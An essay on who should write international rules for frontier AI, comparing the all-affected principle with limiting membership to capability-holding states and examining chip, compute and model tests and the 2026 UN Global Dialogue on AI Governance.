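# Who should make the rules for frontier AI: everyone affected, or the states that hold the capability

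## The two principles and the reasons given for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date and the systems developers build on them. A handful of companies make these models, most of them in the United States and China, but the models affect people in every country. Governments have begun to discuss international rules for frontier AI, some of which would be catastrophic-risk rules, meant to prevent mass-casualty harm or the loss of human control over AI. Before anyone can write such rules, someone has to decide who belongs in the body that writes them.

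The all-affected principle would give everyone affected by a decision some influence over it. Because frontier AI has worldwide effects, this points towards a body open to every state. The capability-holder principle would limit membership to the states, and in some versions the companies, that control frontier models or an input needed to build them, such as advanced chips. A body that includes every state may adopt a rule that no developer obeys, while a body with four or five members may adopt one that suits them and leaves the rest of the world exposed to the danger.

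### A Roman rule about guardians

The all-affected principle goes back to a Latin maxim, *quod omnes tangit*, "what touches all". Melissa Lane, a historian of political thought, traces the maxim's source in an essay in *Taming Economic Power* (2024), part of a collection on the principle edited by the political theorists Archon Fung and Sean Gray. The source is a law the emperor Justinian issued in 531 about a child or other ward whose several guardians held one guardianship in common. Nobody could end that guardianship in court unless all the guardians authorized it, because what touched all of them in the same way needed the approval of all.

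A contributor to Liberty Matters' *Magna Carta* (2015), an online discussion hosted by the Liberty Fund, says the same law required only that the court summon every guardian before acting. The words Lane quotes favour her reading, since they require authorization. Still, the difference between asking people and needing their agreement was there from the start, and it recurs throughout the later argument.

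Medieval lawyers applied the maxim well beyond guardianship. They used it to explain why representatives in early parliaments could bind the people they represented, and why English kings needed general consent for the extraordinary taxes they raised to defend the realm. The Liberty Matters contributor admits that a cynic would call this an artificial stretch, but defends it, arguing that the jurists had found a principle of due process in the text and saw no reason to confine it to wards.

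If everyone must approve, any absent or unwilling party can stop the proceedings. Lane notes that distance was a regular difficulty, with some parties overseas or in the Holy Land. In the thirteenth century, the English jurist Bracton dropped the clause about approval and asked only that the court summon everyone whom the matter touched. Under his version, a person who had been given the chance to speak could not block the result. Bracton also left out the words "in the same way", so the maxim could cover people whom a decision affects unequally.

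Jürgen Habermas has objected that a maxim of court procedure has no bearing on how to justify norms in general. Lane partly agrees. The Roman "all" was a closed list of named people with rights they already held, and a modern version needs some comparable prior claim. For climate change, she proposes two. The first, a right to a fair share of the carbon that humanity can safely emit, has no clear counterpart in AI. The second, a right against the unjust imposition of harm or the risk of harm, applies to AI with little change. If a company in one country trains a system that could cause mass casualties in another, people in the second country bear a risk they never accepted.

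### Who counts as affected

Modern use of the all-affected principle owes most to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. As Fung and Gray recount in *The All-Affected Principle*, Dahl held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government, and he thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion available. He then listed problems with it. Neighbours might need votes on different issues, two of them on schools and a third only on zoning. People who pay more tax might deserve more voice. A Latin American friend of his had suggested, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in US elections, given how those elections affect it.

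Fung and Gray think that the supposed absurdities may be the principle's strength, now that trade, pollution and climate change cross borders so freely. Their version is looser than Dahl's. It says that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, and most contributors to their collection extend this to decisions by companies, charities and even individuals. Their opening example comes from a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries gain a milder climate and others get worse storms, but the people harmed have no vote in Texas. Frontier AI raises much the same problem, since a system built in one country could affect people elsewhere who have no vote there.

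None of this settles who counts as affected. The political scientist Frederick Whelan named this difficulty the boundary problem in 1983. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, by Arrhenius, quotes his observation that democracy is a method by which a group decides, so the group has to exist before anyone can use the method. A vote on who may vote needs its own list of voters, and a vote on that list needs another. Rules for frontier AI raise the same problem. A UN General Assembly vote on who should write them would already assume that all 193 member states get a say, and an agreement among the states that host the leading developers that they are enough would already assume that only those states do.

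Terry Macdonald explains in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* why affectedness can't settle who belongs in a decision-making body without a vote, even though it seems to be a matter of fact. Nobody can say whom a decision will affect without knowing roughly what it will be. But what a body decides depends on who its members are, and fixing the range of decisions in advance would prejudge what those members are there to settle.

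The philosopher Robert Goodin answered this in an influential 2007 article by treating every outcome as open. Everyone whom any possible decision might affect then belongs in the electorate, so he concluded that "virtually everyone" should have a vote on "virtually everything". Goodin accepts this conclusion in principle but calls it wildly impractical. Macdonald objects on different grounds that if the whole world is included on every question, affectedness is no longer needed in the argument, and one could reach the same result from the equal moral worth of persons.

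Goodin's later essay, in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), is closer to something a diplomat could use. He argues that people thought neighbours should govern themselves together because living nearby used to go along with interactions that were frequent, wide-ranging, deep and fairly certain to happen. Nearness is now a poor guide to such interactions, so he thinks a state should extend the vote to distant people who have them with it. Where only some of a state's laws affect these outsiders, he would consider giving them a vote on those laws alone, as federations already divide questions between levels of government. A body with authority only over frontier models would fit that pattern. He expects resistance because people who already have a vote lose power when others get one, and he cites the middle-class voters of nineteenth-century Britain, who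 were in little hurry to extend the franchise after winning it.

Other theorists keep the principle but narrow the group it covers. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, explain that any full version must specify whether a person's interests have to be actually, probably or only possibly affected, and whether all interests count or only weighty ones. According to a 2004 review of her *Inclusion and Democracy*, Iris Marion Young tied the legitimacy of a decision to how far those affected by it could take part in the process.

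Carol Gould, writing in the same collection as Lane, is more exact. She holds that people have a right to democratic input whenever a decision is likely to seriously affect their chances of fulfilling their basic human rights. She bases democracy itself on the right of equal members of a shared undertaking, such as the citizens of a state, to run it together, and applies the all-affected principle to outsiders affected by the members' decisions. The principle has a weakness that bears directly on AI, because someone must decide who is seriously affected, and Gould warns that in practice this may be the people who already hold power.

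The dispute over how broadly to define "everyone affected" matters less for rules on catastrophic risk than for other rules. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that no one can control, would threaten the basic rights of people in every country, so Gould's strict test and Goodin's loose one include nearly the same people. The two tests would include very different groups for a rule on labelling AI-generated images, for example.

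### Objections, and the narrower circle of the all-subjected

In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), a chapter of the same collection, Mark Warren responds to common objections to the principle. One is that as the deciding group grows, the ties among its members weaken and each member's influence shrinks to almost nothing. Warren replies that the groups he has in mind would form around single issues, alongside existing states, as treaty organizations on trade or climate do now. Another objection comes from Robert Nozick's case of the rejected suitors, in which several people want to marry a woman who loves somebody else. Her choice affects all of them deeply, yet nobody thinks they should get a say in it. Warren answers that only interests in self-development and self-determination count. The suitors' claim fails that test because granting it would destroy the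 woman's own power to direct her life.

Warren gives a similar answer to the complaint that almost everyone is affected by almost everything. Warren argues that this is a problem only if every effect produces an equal right to vote. The problem goes away if claims grow with what a person has at stake and if influence can take other forms, such as a hearing or representation by an advocacy group. This seems right, but it creates another difficulty, since a principle that promises only "some influence" is compatible with many institutions, including some that its supporters would dislike.

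The main rival within democratic theory is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those whom the resulting rule binds. Its appeal rests on the old idea that a government that forces people to obey owes them a part in making its laws. The principle also makes it much easier to decide who gets a say. Warren thinks this advantage does not justify leaving out cross-border harms that involve no cross-border law. Goodin, in Fung and Gray, doubts that the principle includes as few people as its defenders suppose. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency, piracy and plotting terrorism, so under the principle these foreigners should have a vote on the relevant laws.

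The all-subjected principle is awkward to apply to frontier AI. Suppose the states with frontier developers agree on safety limits that bind only themselves. Everyone bound has had a say, so under the principle the rest of the world has no complaint, even if the limits are lax and the danger extends to everyone. Now suppose the same states agree to keep advanced chips from everyone else. The rule formally binds their own exporters, but its purpose is to control what others can build. A defender of the principle would have to say whether the would-be buyers are subject to this rule or merely affected by it, because the principle gives a say only to those who are subject to it.

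### Macdonald's institutional reading

Macdonald proposes starting from existing governing bodies instead of an ideal electorate. Researchers can study what these bodies do, which makes it easier to identify whom they affect. She adds that the purpose of including people is to give them real power to advance their interests, so a claim to inclusion depends on whether the particular body has any capacity to advance those interests. On her account, the principle permits a body to leave out affected people if it could do little for them anyway.

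Her example is a company whose operations damage the environment around a community. She argues that including the residents in the company's own decisions often ends up as public relations, because the company is not equipped to serve the community's interests and may be opposed to them. The residents might gain more from a separate body that sets standards, or from one that puts outside pressure on the company. She also argues that inclusion works better where the newcomer shares enough interests with the other participants to act together with them.

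Applied to AI, Macdonald's version of the all-affected principle allows membership to differ between institutions. A state without developers might have a strong claim to a seat where governments set safety standards, but little use for one in a forum where two rivals manage their competition. Macdonald acknowledges that her version can leave existing injustices in place, and even strengthen them. It also comes closer than any other version of the principle to an argument for small groups. But her test is whether a seat benefits the person included, while the usual case for small groups is based on how the seat affects the rule.

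### Why membership might follow capability

The capability-holder principle belongs more to diplomacy than to democratic theory. Negotiators who want a rule on a dangerous technology tend to ask only whose participation they need. There are two separate arguments for this practice, and its defenders often shift from one to the other.

The more common reason for leaving the rules to the states that hold the capability is effectiveness. If a rule bans training models above a certain size without outside inspection, only a party with the chips and engineers to train such a model can keep or break it. A signature from a state that has neither doesn't change how many such models exist, and including that state may slow the talks and bring in demands on other subjects. In the formal version of the argument, the aim is to find the minimum effective coalition, the smallest group whose compliance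 is enough for the rule to achieve its purpose.

This reason rests on an empirical claim, and the facts may count against the people who use it. A state with no frontier developer may still be able to host a data centre for a company that wants to escape the rule, or let smuggled chips pass through its ports. If so, the rule also depends on that state's cooperation.

The source of the holders' leverage also raises a moral doubt. Thomas Christiano, writing on labour markets in Fung and Gray, describes a puzzle about free bargaining in which the party with less at stake can more easily do without an agreement and so gets more power over the terms, though in fairness the party with more at stake should have more. A worker who needs the job to live faces an employer who can hire somebody else. A state that is exposed to frontier AI but controls none of it is in something like the worker's position,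 because it has nothing to withhold. The argument from effectiveness takes that imbalance as given. This may be sensible when the aim is to get a rule at all, but it gives the holders no right to decide for everybody else.

The argument from responsibility is meant to show that the states that hold the capability are entitled to make the rules. It holds that these states create the risk, so they should deal with it, and that it would be unfair to leave the work to bystanders. The premise is strong. Lane reasons similarly about climate change, where the United States and the 28 countries then in the European Union account for just under half of the carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels and cement between 1870 and 2015. But Lane concludes that responsibility brings duties. Those who took more than their share owe compensation, and the people they put at risk gain a right to be heard.

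A state's duty to fix a problem it caused does not give it the sole right to decide what counts as fixing it without a further premise. The owner of a factory that poisons a river should pay to clean it, but it doesn't follow that factory owners should write the water standard. The best candidate for the missing premise is that people who will bear the burdens of a rule should have a say in how heavy those burdens are. That is reasonable, but it restates the all-subjected principle, which is a reason to include the states that hold the capability, but not to exclude others.

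The two grounds lead to different lists of members. A country where one firm makes a machine that every advanced chip factory needs could do a lot to enforce a limit on training, but few people would blame it for a model that a company trained on another continent. A country whose developers released a powerful model for anyone to download, and have since fallen behind, shares responsibility for whatever people do with that model but may contribute nothing to enforcing a rule on new ones.

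### Consultation, vote, veto and obligation

Much of the disagreement over membership comes from confusing consultation, votes, vetoes and obligations. A party is consulted if it has a chance to speak, or at least has its interests considered, before others decide. A party with a vote shares in the decision, and a party with a veto can block it alone. A party is bound by a rule if it must comply, whether or not it helped make the rule.

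Over time, *quod omnes tangit* has largely moved down this scale. On Lane's reading, Justinian's guardians each held a veto, whereas Bracton gave the parties only a hearing. Modern theorists span the same range. Goodin argues for votes. Fung and Gray count a right to speak in a council or at the United Nations as influence, and even accept, as a weaker form, a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choice affects others. Gould argues that decision-makers must hear from distant people rather than merely imagine their interests, and that outsiders who stand to be affected more than the decision-makers should have full rights of participation or representation. Some writers would go further and weight votes by how much each voter has at stake.

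Slogans about who should make the rules hide differences in how international bodies divide power among states. Every member state has a vote in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are non-binding recommendations. The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and its binding decisions oblige all 193 UN members, including the 178 that had no vote. A treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it, so each state can refuse for itself but cannot stop the others from going ahead. Where negotiators work by consensus, every participant in effect also has a veto over the text.

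Arguments that sound opposed can be compatible, because being bound by a rule, being consulted on it and having a vote or veto over it are different things. The claim that a limit on frontier training needs to bind only a few states is consistent with the claim that all states should be consulted on where the limit lies. The argument from effectiveness supports the first claim and gives at most a practical objection to the second, that wide consultation takes time. The all-affected principle, in the versions most of its defenders hold, does not require that every state be able to block a rule. The two principles conflict most over votes and vetoes, especially when the group that profits from something dangerous can permit it without anyone else's consent.

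### From persons to states

The all-affected principle is about persons. Warren says the relevant moral units of a democracy are individuals, not states. International bodies seat governments, so the argument is somewhat weaker when applied to them.

One state, one vote gives Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, the same weight as India, with some 1.4 billion. Christiano suggests that adding up the stakes of individual people may be roughly right between states of different populations, but he acknowledges that he has no full account of how to do it. The membership of a body of governments also shows little about who is affected inside each country. A minister may speak for an industry that hopes to buy frontier systems cheaply while many of the country's workers fear for their jobs. Translators or illustrators whose trade the same models undercut in fifty countries share an interest across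 borders, but no government has the task of representing them as a group. Unborn people, who have as much reason as anyone to care about a catastrophic-risk rule, have no seat.

The Roman case offers a partial solution. In Justinian's law, the guardians had the right to approve, while the interests at stake were largely the ward's. Lane takes this as a precedent for letting some people speak on behalf of others, and she discusses ombudspersons for future generations and court-appointed representatives for those who cannot speak for themselves. A government can be a guardian in this sense, but some are much better guardians than others, and giving every state an equal seat ignores the difference. A government that forbids its citizens to debate AI gets the same seat as one that has asked them what they want, although the principle that justifies the seat gives the first government a much weaker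 claim to it.

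## Which states each principle would admit

Under the all-affected principle, the obvious starting point for membership is the UN's 193 member states. The capability-holder principle has no existing list, so somebody has to decide what counts as a capability and how much of it a state needs. Fairly small changes in those decisions can more than double the membership.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed a core group of leading countries for the AI summits, the meetings of governments and companies that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The core group would deal with the most advanced AI and choose future hosts, while a wider set of countries discussed how AI could serve the public interest. As example criteria for the core group, they suggested national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentrations of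 expert talent, and existing or forthcoming regulation. They did not include chips, and they set no thresholds. A state might qualify on its regulation alone, even if nobody there could build a frontier model.

Tests of the capability itself are easier to apply. A state might count as a holder if it hosts a frontier model developer, an essential step in chip production, or a large share of the world's AI computing power.

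### Three tests for a capability holder

American institutions released 50 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 30 and South Korean institutions 5, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's HAI institute. Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong had one each. The figures come from a database kept by Epoch AI, a research organization. Its staff select models that are state of the art, historically significant or widely cited, so a notable model can be far from the frontier.

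Epoch AI has also estimated the computation used to train individual models. Its list, with data from about mid-2025, has 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The developers on the list are in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Above 10²⁶, every model with an estimate is American, so a threshold set there would admit only the United States.

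*Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg's personal data dashboard, shows that by August 2026 the United States and China together accounted for nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models. Poleg uses the same database as Stanford, so his figure does not independently confirm Stanford's, and it covers only the models in that database. Still, a strict version of the model test admits only these two states. Epoch AI has pointed out that any fixed threshold would need raising over time because more and more models pass it.

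The chip test admits different states. Stanford HAI reports that chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. The leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, which moves data in and out of the processors quickly, are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Chipmakers depend on the Dutch company ASML for lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, because only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines used in the most advanced factories. China fails this test because the other leading producers don't depend on Huawei, a Chinese company that designs AI chips and has a small but growing share of the total.

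Computing power is the hardest of the three to measure by country. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. It counts 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, but ignores the size of the buildings and how much computing power they hold. Germany's higher count therefore doesn't make it more important than China to a limit on training. On Poleg's figures, only the United States and China have a large share of computing power, so a strict version of this test adds no new members.

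The table shows that more states qualify under a loose reading than under a strict one. Under the strict reading, a state needs a developer at or near the top, a chip-making step with no substitute, or a leading share of computing power. Under the loose reading, it needs only one notable model in 2025 or one trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a major supplier to one of the chip-making steps, or very large AI data centres, built or planned. Germany and Japan qualify under the loose reading because the German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors in ASML's machines and Japanese firms make much of the light-sensitive coating needed for lithography.

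| Test | New members, strict reading | Strict total | New members, loose reading | Loose total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts a developer of a frontier model | United States, China | 2 | United States, China, South Korea, France, United Kingdom, Canada, Saudi Arabia | 7 |
| Hosts an indispensable step in chip production | Taiwan, South Korea, Netherlands | 5 | Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, Germany | 11 |
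| Hosts a large share of AI computing power | None | 5 | United Arab Emirates, and possibly others | At least 12 |
| Mines minerals that the hardware needs | None | 5 | DR Congo, South Africa, and possibly others | At least 14 |

The United States is the only state that passes the model, chip and computing tests on the strict reading.

### Borderline cases

Whether France or the United Kingdom has the better claim depends on the wording of the model test. Epoch AI estimates that the French company Mistral used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train one of its models, so France passes a test set at 10²⁵. Epoch AI's list includes no British-owned company. But Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so the British claim is stronger than the French one if the test is where the researchers work. DeepMind's American parent can, however, decide to train its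 models elsewhere. France's place is also insecure, because the Mistral figure draws on benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's estimates of computation from such scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

By contrast, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have large plans for data centres but few models. Both announced very large AI projects in 2025, mostly with American partners, though neither is among the 15 countries with the most data centres in Stanford's count. The one Saudi model on Epoch AI's list, from the oil company Aramco, has a low-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so a small downward correction would take it off the list.

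The Gulf states' claim to a seat therefore depends on what the rule would require. If inspectors must enter data centres to check what companies are training there, they need the host government's consent, whoever owns the chips. A rule on chip supply would need much less from the Gulf states, since the United States can restrict which chips reach them.

Taiwan passes the chip test more clearly than anyone else, but it has no seat at the UN. In 1971 the General Assembly recognized the People's Republic of China as China's only lawful representative. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of its territory and objects to Taiwan joining bodies made up of states. The strict list of five includes both Taiwan and China, so it would be difficult to admit everyone on it to the same body, and China is too important to leave out.

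An AI body could get around this by copying an existing formula, if China agreed. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory and to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum as Chinese Taipei, and China is a member of both. The body could instead leave Taiwan out and rely on the American and Dutch governments, whose companies supply TSMC with designs and machines. Taiwan would then have to follow rules made without it, although it meets the capability-holder principle's own standard better than most of the members. Giving TSMC itself a seat would raise the separate problem of whether to admit companies as members. Taiwan's bargaining position could also weaken, because TSMC began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025.

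### How far down the supply chain

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, two African governments made a claim based on minerals. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and connected this to the continent's minerals and the need to process more of them there. Both governments applied the reasoning of the capability-holder principle to states it usually excludes.

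The claim is hard to dismiss on the principle's wording alone, because the principle covers necessary inputs and chips require mined materials. Its success depends on how easily buyers could do without the supplier. DR Congo mines well over half of the world's cobalt, but most cobalt goes into batteries, and AI companies could probably outbid other users for the small amounts that chips need. Stopping Congolese exports would therefore affect frontier training slowly and partially, while stopping TSMC's factories would almost end the supply of new leading chips. The minerals give much less leverage over AI than the factories do. Mining regions have a better claim under the all-affected principle, since their people are harmed by the industry and see few of its benefits.

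The list of states that hold the capability also has no natural cut-off. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, counts both critical minerals and training data among AI's globally sourced raw materials. If supplying training data counts, the list includes every country whose people have written much on the internet, which is nearly all of them. States that already qualify have an interest in drawing the line just after their own contribution. A defensible cut-off would depend on the rule in question and include the states whose refusal would defeat it.

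### Who could be left off the all-affected list

The all-affected principle starts with all 193 UN member states, and only a narrow definition of "affected" would exclude any of them. Counting only states whose people use frontier AI would first exclude the countries with the least internet access, yet several of their governments complain that they may be left without the technology. Suminwa told the General Assembly that the digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide", and Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, gave a similar warning. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence also treats missed uses of AI as a governance problem. If going without AI counts as being affected, a state qualifies whether or not it has the technology.

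A definition based on jobs has the same problem. Countries with many farmers and few office workers would look less exposed, but they might also gain the least. A definition based on mass-casualty harm would include everyone, as the example of an engineered pandemic showed.

States can be affected by the rules as well as by the technology. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September 2026 that he took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Limits on American and Chinese companies could determine which systems people in Pakistan can buy.

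On any reasonable definition, then, all 193 states still count as affected. This gives some support to Macdonald's complaint that affectedness doesn't narrow the choice of rule-makers once everybody is included. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued at the General Assembly that a technology that will affect every state needs rules that every state has had the opportunity to shape. Her wording doesn't necessarily imply that every state should have a vote on those rules.

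The affected states also want different things. Jahangir and Hendrix quote Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refusing to surrender his country's technological future to "paranoia", and report that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance.

Admitting every UN member would still leave people out. The 23 million people in Taiwan are as exposed to frontier AI as anyone, but Taiwan's disputed status keeps it out of the UN and would also make it hard to seat in a body whose membership depended on chips. Kosovo has no UN seat, and Palestine is an observer without a vote. Hong Kong, which had a notable AI model of its own in 2025, is represented only through China. Stateless people have no government to represent them.

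Some groups inside member states are in a similar position. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence points out that much of the world has little training data, and that AI systems can be biased when they fail to reflect the world's languages and cultures. If the models serve a linguistic minority badly, its own government may have no interest in raising the matter.

### Who has taken part so far

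The best-known count of actual participation comes from the same advisory body, which looked at seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven states were party to all of them and 118 to none. UN News (2025) and the Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) repeat these figures from the 2024 report, so their numbers also date from about the middle of 2024.

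The sample consisted of the AI principles that the OECD and the G20 adopted in 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration and a ministerial declaration from the 2024 Seoul summit. A state counted as a party if it had endorsed the relevant text. Membership of the European Union or the African Union alone was not enough.

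Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the members of the G7, were party to all seven initiatives. No other state could have been, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. Two other states were party to the remaining six, so leaving out the G7 statement would only increase the top group from seven states to nine.

The figure of 118 depends more on which agreements are counted. The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence left out the UN's own texts, including a General Assembly resolution on AI that states adopted unanimously in March 2024. If taking part in that decision counts as endorsement, the number of states outside every initiative falls from 118 to zero. The sample also excludes regional agreements but includes the convention of the Council of Europe, which has 46 European members, presumably because some states from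 outside Europe helped draft it. Including the convention helps explain why only 1 of the 52 states in the UN's Western and Eastern European groups was party to none of the initiatives, compared with 48 of the 54 in the African group.

Seven initiatives is also a small sample. In October 2023 Global Partners Digital (2023), a digital rights organization, found more than 50 active international initiatives on AI governance, nearly a quarter of them from within the UN system.

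Participation is still uneven. The advisory body found that 162 of the 193 states were party to two initiatives or fewer. In a separate index of 40 countries, cited by the World Internet Conference, only six had signed all five of the AI safety declarations it tracked. Both counts record signatures, which are a poor guide to influence because a state can sign a text that others wrote.

The pattern of participation fits neither membership list. Of the five states on the strict capability list, only the United States was party to all seven initiatives. China, South Korea and the Netherlands are outside the G7, and the count covers only UN members, so it omits Taiwan. The loose list fits better because it contains every G7 member except Italy, but it also contains China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The states party to all seven initiatives look more like an alliance of rich democracies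 than a group defined by capability.

Some newer groups have formed around shared policy positions. In September 2026 Finland and Norway, which are on neither version of the capability list, launched a call for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards for frontier models. According to the Norwegian government, 22 leaders supported it at the launch. They qualified by agreeing with the text, whatever their countries could build.

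## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance: a forum open to every state

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a UN meeting in which every member state can take part on equal terms, whether or not it has an AI industry. Of the forums that governments have set up for AI, it comes closest to the all-affected principle. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue cannot write rules, but the positions governments took there and at the General Assembly in September 2026 give some idea of the rules a universal body would write.

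### What the Dialogue may decide

The General Assembly created the Dialogue on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). Governments had committed to it a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a UN text on digital technology. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, though any of its 193 members could have asked for one.

Participants discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned, according to the United Nations' official website, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The agenda has seven topics, including safe and trustworthy systems, the compatibility of national approaches, human rights, and the gaps in computing power and skills between countries. Military AI appears to be outside the agenda, because the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, a July 2025 draft of the resolution, limited the work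 to the non-military domain.

The Dialogue cannot bind a state, inspect a developer or approve a model. Every state can take part, but so far there has been nothing to vote on or veto.

That changes a little in 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the new co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The UN usually decides by consensus, which would give each state an effective veto. One co-chair is the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, and the other is the ambassador of South Korea, which is on the strict list of capability holders.

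The resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which must present its findings at every Dialogue. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three-year terms. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to IT-Online. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count* notes that appointments must balance gender and geography. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Membership therefore follows neither principle closely, since members are chosen for their expertise and regional balance keeps them from all coming from the countries with the leading laboratories.

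The Panel published its preliminary report shortly before the Geneva session. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing and meeting summary, describes the report's main findings. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, and methods for controlling AI systems lag behind what the systems can do. The Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend any policies, arguing that recommendations would politicize the evidence.

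The Dialogue's future is less secure than the Panel's. Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* described the Dialogue as annual, but Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion in which some specialists said that its current mandate covers only one more session. If they are right, the Dialogue will end after the New York session unless the Assembly renews it.

### What came out of Geneva

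CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the session brought delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, gives higher figures of nearly 170 states and more than 4,200 participants. Even on the higher figures, more than 20 UN members were absent.

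Attendance was still much wider than at earlier AI meetings. Only 75 states were party to any of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body counted in 2024. If each of the 163 delegations represented a UN member, at least 88 came from states outside all seven. But attending a meeting commits a government to less than endorsing a text does, and the states with the most advanced AI may have had the least reason to treat the meeting as important. The United States sent a working-level adviser from the White House science office, who talked mainly about AI adoption and economic growth.

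Cost may keep some states away more than lack of interest does. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that holding the sessions in Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa barriers. A small government with no mission in Geneva has the same right to speak as France but must pay more to attend.

The 2026 co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It is their own account of the meeting, and states did not adopt it as a joint text. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed:

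- AI holds great promise for development, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and that countries gain capacity as well as access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so more investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
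- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to meet.

None of the four mentions frontier models, catastrophic risk or a specific duty on developers. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance, which are most of the issues that would need to be settled before anyone could write rules.

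Even the third area looks doubtful. According to the EJIL: Talk! analysis, the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large coalition of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's and Türkiye's statements didn't either, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay all based their positions on human rights law. The analysis concludes that human rights divide governments, and that universal access to the technology is the only theme likely to produce commitments. It may read too much into omissions, since a short speech leaves out many things the speaker supports. But the G77 statement represents well over half of the UN's members, and a universal body would need their agreement.

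### Capacity first or safety first

Before the Geneva meeting, the organizers ran six months of regional, thematic and online consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to build, use and regulate AI. IT-Online also reported that transparency, accountability and human oversight ranked high, and that more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue beyond July.

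If governments wrote rules in this order of priority, the first would probably cover funding, training and access to computing power. Duties on frontier developers would come later, or as part of a bargain in which poorer states support safety obligations in return for help. A rule on catastrophic risk would then depend on how much help richer states were willing to give.

However, the ranking does not show that governments oppose safety rules. A state can put capacity first and still support a limit on frontier training, particularly if nobody there trains frontier models, since it would give up nothing. Capacity is also partly a safety measure. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) point out that a national regulator that cannot evaluate a frontier model leaves a gap in detection and response that is a problem for everyone.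 They write from Southeast Asia, where they say regulators are struggling to keep pace with foreign technology.

A single ranking for all governments also doesn't show what each one wanted. The United States and China could both have put safety first without changing the overall result, because they are two governments among many. Anyone could send a submission, so the other groups' rankings depend on who had the time and interest to write.

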